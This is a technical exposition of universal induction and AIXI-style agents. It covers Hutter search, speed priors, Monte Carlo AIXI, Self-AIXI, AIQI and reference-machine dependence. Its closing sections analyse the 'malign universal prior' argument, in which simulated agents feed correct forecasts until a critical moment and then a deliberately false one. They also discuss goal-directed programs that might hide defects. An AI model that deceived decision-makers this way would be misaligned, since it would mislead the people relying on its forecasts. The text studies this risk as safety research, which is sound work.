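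Levin search multiplies the time by about $2^{\ell(p)}$ and has to check each answer. Hutter's algorithm doesn't need to check answers, because it has a proof that the program is correct, but it adds $c_p$ steps. Suppose $p$ has 40 bits, its proof has 200, and the number of steps needed to check a proof is exactly the square of its length. Then $c_p$ is about $5\times10^{66}$ steps, while Levin search multiplies the time by about $10^{12}$. If an answer is quick to check, Levin search is faster unless $p$ takes more than about $5\times10^{54}$ steps.

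The proof search doesn't depend on the input, so if we save its progress, we incur $c_p$ only once for a whole series of inputs. The search also requires a precise specification, and Hutter says his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

The "shortest" in the title comes from applying the algorithm to the shortest program that provably computes the function. This adds only a fixed number of instructions, so the resulting program is nearly as short as possible and has the same kind of time bound. Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster. The algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs that have no proof.

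### The speed prior

We can also make the prior itself computable by giving slow programs less weight. Schmidhuber's speed prior does this, and *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* suggests using it to scale AIXI down. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) introduces a variant, $S_{Kt}$, which divides each program's weight by its running time, so that a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has weight $2^{-30}$. If a source is computable in polynomial time, the loss bound for a predictor using $S_{Kt}$ is only a logarithmic factor worse than Solomonoff's. For Schmidhuber's original version, no such bound was known unless the data came from a similar prior. Computing the original still takes exponential time, and the known method for computing the variant takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

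### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) wrote that attempts to scale these ideas down had not yet produced a practical algorithm in mainstream use. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It replaces the mixture over programs with a mixture over much simpler models, and estimates future rewards by random sampling instead of calculating them in full.

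The models are prediction suffix trees. A tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, up to a fixed maximum, and its shape determines how many of them matter. For example, it might use only the last bit if that was a 1, but the last two if it was a 0. For each context, the tree counts the bits that followed. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives another 1 the probability

$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1},$$

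which is 0.875 after three ones and no zeros. Trees with a shorter code for their shape get more weight.

With contexts of up to six bits, there are about 210 billion tree shapes. A method called context-tree weighting calculates the exact mixture over all of them while updating only seven nodes for each new bit. It can do this because different trees share branches. For each context $s$ below the maximum length, the method stores

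$$P_s=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}.$$

Here $P_{\text{count}}$ is the probability of the bits seen in context $s$, computed from the counts for $s$ alone. $P_{0s}$ and $P_{1s}$ are the mixtures for the two contexts that are one bit longer. The term with $P_{\text{count}}$ corresponds to trees that stop at $s$, and the term with $P_{0s}$ and $P_{1s}$ corresponds to trees that branch further.

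The agent's action bits become part of the context, but the agent doesn't update the counts when it reads these bits. So the trees predict only percepts, given the actions, as AIXI's mixture does.

### Sampling the future

A full calculation of future rewards would be infeasible even with this simple model. One of the test problems, a version of Pac-Man, has four actions and $2^{16}$ possible observations in each cycle. Looking four cycles ahead means considering $2^{72}$ branches, or about $5\times10^{21}$, without counting different rewards.

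Monte Carlo AIXI instead simulates one possible future at a time and builds a tree from the results. At a position it has visited before, it picks the action $a$ with the largest

$$\bar V_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}},$$

where $\bar V_a$ is the average reward after $a$ so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $T$ is the number of visits to the position, $T_a$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ there, and $C$ controls the amount of exploration. With $C=1$, an action with an average of 0.6 after 90 trials scores 0.83, while one with an average of 0.4 after 10 trials scores 1.08. The second is therefore next.

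After each simulated action, the search samples a percept from the learned mixture. When the simulation reaches a new position, the search adds it to the tree and then picks actions at random until the planning horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the average for every position the simulation passed through. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that a full calculation with the same model would give.

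During a simulation, the agent also updates its model with the simulated percepts and undoes these updates afterwards. It can therefore plan to use information it doesn't yet have.

### The nine test problems

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on two mazes, a grid world, two versions of the Tiger problem, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors, a three-card form of poker and Pac-Man. The agent had to learn the rules of each from its observations and rewards.

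In the tiger problem, gold is behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for finding the tiger, and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. Opening a door immediately has an expected reward of −45. Opening the indicated door has an expected reward of −6.5 after one observation and about 6.7 after two that agree, so a good agent has to listen at least twice before opening a door.

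In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best policy plays scissors until it loses to rock and then plays paper, which is certain to win. This policy earns an average reward of 0.25 per round, compared with 0.1 for an agent that plays at random and uses paper only after the opponent happens to win with rock. The agent has to learn the opponent's habit and plan to trigger it.

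In the poker game, no agent can average more than 1/18 per round against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. Nobody knew the best policy for Pac-Man. The player has to avoid four ghosts in a 17 by 17 maze, and sees only the adjacent walls, whatever is in a direct line of sight and a vague indication of nearby food.

Veness and colleagues call their results encouraging. Their test problems were a real test of learning and planning together in 2009, but most are tiny, and the best policy is easy to compute when the rules are known.

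The design also has limits that more computing time alone wouldn't remove. For example, if a door opens after exactly 1,000 knocks and the observations don't show the count, a tree that uses only the last 100 bits can't learn the rule. The argument that the agent eventually achieves the best average reward applies only to environments with fixed rules that depend on a limited number of past cycles and allow recovery from every mistake. The agent's designers acknowledge that even this argument is not completely rigorous.

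A short planning horizon also weakens exploration, as in the earlier example with actions L and R, so Veness and colleagues force the agent to explore occasionally.

In this search, the learned distribution makes likely percepts appear more often in the simulations, but it doesn't suggest promising actions. Inside the tree, the search picks actions by their average reward and how often they have been tried, and beyond the tree it picks them at random. Veness and colleagues left it to future work to learn a better policy for the random part. Levin tree search, by contrast, uses a learned policy to decide which sequences of actions to examine first.

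### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, does use a learned distribution over actions. This is its mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which it keeps alongside AIXI's mixture $\xi$. In each cycle it chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<k},a),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between a model of the agent and a model of the environment. The learned distribution doesn't guide a search through future actions here, because it takes the place of that search.

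How well this works depends on what Self-AIXI predicts about its own later actions. Suppose 20 cycles remain in the example with L and R, and Self-AIXI expects to choose L in all later cycles whatever happens. Then R is worth $0.2+19\times0.6=11.6$ and L is worth 12, so it chooses L. If it instead expects to continue with R after a reward and otherwise return to L, R is worth 13.12, the same as for AIXI. An agent that has always chosen L has little evidence for the second prediction. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* notes that Self-AIXI still has to make sure it explores enough.

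Under certain conditions, Self-AIXI performs as well as AIXI in the limit. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, it is crucial that $\zeta$ includes the agent's own policy. This is hard to arrange because the policy is defined in terms of $\zeta$. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses reflective oracles to construct a class that contains the agent's policy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* criticises the original convergence proof for relying on ad hoc assumptions and gives a proof of near-optimality without them.

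### Predicting reward directly

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction, except for a fixed fraction $\tau$ of the time, when it chooses at random. Most practical reinforcement learning also works without a model, but the paper presents AIQI as the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

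AIQI learns from its own record of actions, percepts and later rewards. It adds up the rewards over the next $H$ cycles, giving later ones less weight, and rounds the total to one of $M$ levels. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, stopping the sum at $H=44$ and rounding to $M=100$ levels each introduce an error of at most one percent of the maximum total.

The total for the previous cycle isn't known until 43 more cycles have passed, so AIQI uses at least 44 separate predictors, each of which learns from at most one total every 44 cycles. With 44 predictors, each has learned from about 100 totals after 4,400 cycles. Each predictor is a mixture over many rules for forecasting totals. As with Self-AIXI, the mixture has to include the correct rule, even though that rule depends on how AIQI itself behaves.

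The mixture in the theory is not computable, but the paper reports experiments with a computable approximation. AIQI has no planning search for a learned distribution to guide.

With suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's current history. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, has this property for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. The property does not rule out irreversible mistakes. Suppose one of two actions leads into a trap the agent cannot leave, and the agent acts at random one percent of the time. It has at least a 99.3 percent chance of falling into the trap within 1,000 cycles. From then on it counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

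## The choice of reference machine

AIQI's random actions can free it from a bias in its starting weights, though they can also lead it into a trap. AIXI doesn't act at random, so its behaviour depends much more on those weights, which depend on the reference machine.

### What 100 extra bits cost

The invariance theorem limits how much two machines can disagree about program lengths. Suppose the right hypothesis takes 100 bits more on one machine than on another. The cost depends on what we use the hypothesis for:

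| Use | Better machine | 100 extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: bound on the total squared error, for $k=1{,}000$ | 347 | 381 |
| Levin search: $t/p$ for a solution | 1 second | $4\times10^{22}$ years |
| AIXI: remaining cycles above which it tries R | 6 | $8\times10^{30}$ |

The last row refers to the example with actions L and R, where the environment that rewards R now takes 100 more bits to describe.

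If changing the reference machine adds 100 bits to a program's length, the bound on prediction error rises by only about 35, because it depends on the logarithm of the program's weight. Search time is multiplied by $2^{100}$, because it is proportional to $1/p$.

A designer can change these lengths by changing the machine's instruction set. Suppose a machine has 16 equally probable instructions, so that each takes four bits, and a solution uses 12 of them. If a test takes a microsecond, $t/p$ is about nine years. Adding 16 ready-made functions to the instruction set means every instruction takes five bits. If one of the functions replaces eight of the solution's instructions, the solution shrinks from 48 bits to 25 and $t/p$ falls to 34 seconds. If the solution can't use any of them, it grows to 60 bits and $t/p$ rises to about 36,500 years.

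### Putting knowledge into the machine

In his 2003 lecture, Solomonoff called the dependence on the machine a "Necessary Feature". He thought it was only half true that one universal distribution is enough for all problems. It will work, but for most problems the errors will shrink very slowly, so he recommended a different distribution for each field. If we have a good idea which functions a problem needs, we should add them to the machine's instruction set. If we are less sure, we can add a general library, such as parts of Mathematica or Matlab.

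Solomonoff compared having no prior information to having no food, water or air. People are never in that situation, because they are born with assumptions about the world that let them learn to walk and talk. His position is close to Nemenman's objection at Whistler that whenever learning succeeds, somebody has already chosen a suitable measure. But Solomonoff's machine stays universal, so a poor choice of functions delays learning without making it impossible.

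We have to choose the machine before we see the data, or we could pick one that prints the data from a one-bit program. If somebody tries 1,024 machines and reports only the best result, we should add ten bits to the program length, because it takes ten bits to specify which machine they picked. Solomonoff points out that if the machine is fixed in advance, all of the data can serve as a test.

### From M to M′

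A machine can also acquire knowledge from the problems it solves. Solomonoff imagines 100 induction problems, $X_1$ to $X_{100}$. Here $M$ stands for the reference machine, and we can write $P_M$ for the universal prior on it. After the first problem, he changes $M$ to a new machine $M'$ (unrelated to the normalised prior), chosen so that $M'$ predicts $X_2$ exactly as $M$ would if it had both problems in front of it:

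$$P_{M'}(X_2)=\frac{P_M(X_1X_2)}{P_M(X_1)}.$$

This is the rule for continuing a sequence, with $X_1$ as the known part. If we apply it again to get $M''$, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$P_{M''}(X_3)=\frac{P_{M'}(X_2X_3)}{P_{M'}(X_2)}=\frac{P_M(X_1X_2X_3)}{P_M(X_1X_2)}.$$

Changing the reference machine is the same operation as conditioning on the data, so the latest machine contains everything learned from the earlier problems, and we no longer need to store those problems separately.

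Solomonoff says that one can find such a machine exactly but that the construction is very time consuming. He gives no proof, and the paper has only "(reference)" where the citation should be. If we care only about forecasts, a simple construction works. Let $M'$ run $M$ and print only what $M$ prints after $X_1$. If $M$'s output does not begin with $X_1$, $M'$ prints nothing. Once we normalise, the forecasts of $M'$ are exactly those of $M$ after $X_1$. $M'$ is also universal because, for any machine, some program makes $M$ print $X_1$ and then imitate that machine.

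However, this version of $M'$ doesn't speed up a search, because its programs still have to reproduce $X_1$ and so are as long as before. To shorten them, we would have to scale up their weights to sum to one, which requires knowing $P_M(X_1)$. No program can compute this number for every $X_1$, even to within a factor of two.

In practice, Solomonoff looks for a short code for $X_1$ and changes the machine to use it. Ideally, we would search for one short code for all 100 problems together, but this takes far too long. Suppose each solution takes 20 bits once the machine knows the earlier ones. Solving the problems one at a time takes about $100\times2^{20}$ tests, or under two minutes at a microsecond each. Searching for all the solutions at once would mean finding a 2,000-bit code, which would take about $2^{2000}$ tests.

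Going one problem at a time also has a drawback. Suppose three programs reproduce $X_1$, with lengths of 20, 21 and 21 bits. Exact conditioning gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the update keeps only the shortest program, gives it half of the total probability and leaves the other half to the original machine, each of the other two programs takes 22 bits instead of the two bits it would take with exact conditioning. For prediction, this adds at most about seven to the error bound. But if $X_2$ needs one of the discarded programs, the search takes about a million times longer than with exact conditioning.

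### A universal prior that traps AIXI

Updating corrects a bad choice of machine only if the data can contradict it. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" is a universal prior that an agent's data never contradict, because the agent never performs the test that would contradict it.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and let $\xi$ be AIXI's usual mixture. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we express the value of a policy as a weighted average of its future rewards. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 and continues to do so forever. The new mixture is

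$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because it contains $\xi$ with a positive weight and so gives every computable environment some probability.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees. Its experience therefore never changes the odds between them, and $\nu$ keeps a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the agent deviates, it expects nothing from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, so deviating is worth at most

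$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

The policy $\pi$ has the same value under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$, so AIXI keeps following $\pi$ as long as its expected reward from doing so exceeds $\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent assigns $\nu$ a probability of 99 percent. If $\pi$ is "always choose L", the agent expects 0.6 from L and less than 0.01 from R, so it never tries R, however many cycles remain. In a prediction task, Leike and Hutter let $\pi$ guess every third bit correctly and the others wrongly. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3 per cycle, while random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward is unaffected, because the threatened loss is in later rewards.

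The machine behind this prior can be similar to an ordinary one. According to Leike and Hutter, running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is seven bits, which would add only about 2.4 to a predictor's error bound, but the same change of machine is enough to keep AIXI from ever exploring.

A second construction makes every action look equally good to an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine treats the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask. If bit $t$ of the mask is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action in cycle $t$ before passing it to the rest of the program. The mask bits are coin flips, so the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does. The agent can't learn the mask from experience, because each bit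 applies to only one cycle. For a lifetime of 100 cycles, the original machine's programs become 100 bits longer, which is the handicap in the table above. The construction no longer works if we extend the agent's life beyond $m$ cycles without changing the machine.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

The choice of reference machine most undermines results that measure an agent by a universal mixture. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They choose a computable policy that does almost as badly as possible and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for it.

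We can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose the test's weights so that it scores badly. Suppose AIXI's first action is $a$. We put nearly all of the weight on an environment where $a$ leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while many simple policies score close to 1. Conversely, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal mixture gives it nearly the highest score.

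Since every policy is Pareto optimal and no policy is self-optimising for all computable environments, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both meaningful and independent of the reference machine. They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards still converge to the correct values, even when a dogmatic prior keeps those rewards low.

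The theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that a machine based on an ordinary programming language would behave like this. Leike and Hutter regard their machines as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine is. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to assign each machine a probability based on how likely other machines are to simulate it. He looked for probabilities that this process leaves unchanged and proved that none exist. One could instead require short translations to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The requirement would also have to be very strict to exclude the dogmatic machine, whose translations are short in both directions if $\pi$ is simple.

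Other repairs change the agent instead of the machine. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of exploration to AIXI. On average over time, its expected reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, in every computable environment and on every reference machine. But it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lower its reward or be dangerous. Like AIQI, it can also meet this criterion after falling into a trap, because the criterion counts only the reward that is still achievable. Mixing two guiding distributions safeguards guided search with a much smaller downside, because a failed candidate only wastes time.

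### Agents inside the programs

The bad machines above are bad because somebody designed them that way. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the universal prior might be "malign" even on an ordinary machine. Mark Xu worked the argument out at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes. $M$ takes no account of running time, so life may evolve in these universes and have as long as it likes to think.
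2. Some of the inhabitants work out that their universe has a short program, and that its output therefore influences anyone who predicts with the universal prior. They would like to use that influence.
3. They find places in their universe that a short program might read out as its output, and they control what appears there.
4. They write out the data that some important decision-maker elsewhere is receiving. These are correct up to a critical moment, when they switch to a false continuation.
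5. A program of this kind is shorter than the honest explanation of the same data.

The last premise is the surprising one. Suppose the data come from a camera. The honest program has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out this camera from everything else in the universe. The agents don't care about most cameras. If only one in a trillion possible data sources informs an important decision, the agents save about 40 bits by considering only those that do.

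Until the critical moment, the two programs make the same forecasts, like $\nu$ and $\xi$ in the dogmatic prior. The agents' program is eliminated after its first false forecast. The convergence theorem still limits the total error but not when errors occur, and here the agents choose the worst moments for them.

### How many bits would it take?

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the agents can't see their program's output. The machine writes on the output tape but never reads from it, so nothing in the simulated universe depends on the tape's contents. A machine might have 80 output rules with three options each, and the agents would have no evidence about which of the $3^{80}$ combinations is the real one.

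Christiano replied in the discussion that the agents don't have to know. They can send their message through many channels at once and ignore those they can't control. The honest program also needs an output rule, which has to pick out a particular camera whose builders didn't try to make it easy to find. Agents who want a short program to read their message will put it somewhere much easier to specify. This seems a good answer to the claim that they are powerless, since only the difference in length between the two output rules matters.

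It doesn't show that the difference is in their favour. A program could also look for data used in important decisions and continue them honestly, without any agents. The *Response* gives rough estimates, in bits, with ranges of 50 percent confidence:

| Requirement | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program hasn't produced any output yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
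| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **All of the above** | **96** | |
| **Direct program without agents** | **30** | 18–100 |

On these estimates, the direct program is $2^{66}$ times as probable. But at the low end of every range, the agents need only 47 bits, fewer than the high end for the direct program. Christiano also disputed the comparison, arguing that the direct program has to recognise important decisions, whereas a program that looks for a deliberate signal can be simpler because the agents will choose whatever signal is easiest to find.

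Nobody has a way to measure these numbers, and they also depend on the reference machine. The dispute is over a few dozen bits, and the invariance constant between two ordinary languages can easily be larger. We could try Solomonoff's remedy and build a description of the camera into the machine. This would shorten the honest program, but the agents' program could use the description too.

### Can computable agents manipulate an incomputable prior?

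The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The agents live in a computable universe, so they can't compute $M$ or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate somebody who uses a computable approximation, but it isn't clear that influencing the approximation would also influence $M$, or vice versa. And if the approximation includes their own universe, they would be simulating themselves, which is always slower than real time. By the time the simulation reached the moment when somebody reads their output, that moment would be far in their past.

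One reply in the discussion compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess how the government will decide whom to trust without building a copy of it and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist had already conceded that the agents might reason ahead of a slow simulation, but thought it would be much harder to work out what they wanted to say in a distant future. Another commenter thought the scenario was confused rather than the argument wrong, because everything depends on how somebody came to be using an incomputable prior.

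In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth partly withdraws his earlier scepticism. He had reasoned that if the universal prior gives significant weight to the possibility of a simulation, then so should we, and nobody has manipulated anything. He now says that Solomonoff induction leaves out something we know, that its data reach a computer or a living being. A program therefore needs extra bits to rule out places such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Programs with agents in them can do without many of these bits, because the agents are interested only in decision-makers.

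Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The agents' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants have to care about other universes and may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same plan. Their hypothesis also loses weight with each important moment that passes without interference. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". By contrast, David Matolcsi thinks the argument hardly needs Solomonoff induction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* (2024), he replaces that part with a more general argument.

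### Searches that run their best candidates

Levin search is much less vulnerable to the original argument than $M$ is, because Levin search limits running time. Suppose a 40-bit program takes $10^{40}$ steps to simulate a universe until its inhabitants produce some output. The search would then need about $t/p \approx 10^{52}$ steps to reach that output, which is more than $10^{35}$ years at a billion steps per second. It would find almost any other solution first.

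A time limit excludes programs that simulate whole universes, but it may not exclude every program with its own goals. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes restricting Solomonoff induction to programs below a fixed length and running time, which keeps the error bound relative to any predictor within those limits. A critic replies that the limits would also exclude a full simulation of our own universe, so the successful programs would be shortcuts. One of them might be an efficient learning program with its own goals, which could predict correctly for years before giving a false forecast. The critic offers perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the error bounds rule this out.

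A reliable check on candidate programs helps a great deal. If the task is to factor a number, a candidate that prints a correct factor has solved the problem, whatever else it does internally. The search must still run the candidate in isolation, so that it can affect only its own output. A few examples are a much weaker check on a program meant for later use. If the machine then changes from $M$ to $M'$, the accepted program becomes easier to reuse, and any hidden defect can spread to later solutions.

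AIXI acts directly on its forecasts, with no separate check. Suppose a program predicts correctly for every action AIXI takes and falsely predicts disaster for the others. The program keeps its weight indefinitely, because AIXI never takes the actions that would show the prediction to be false.
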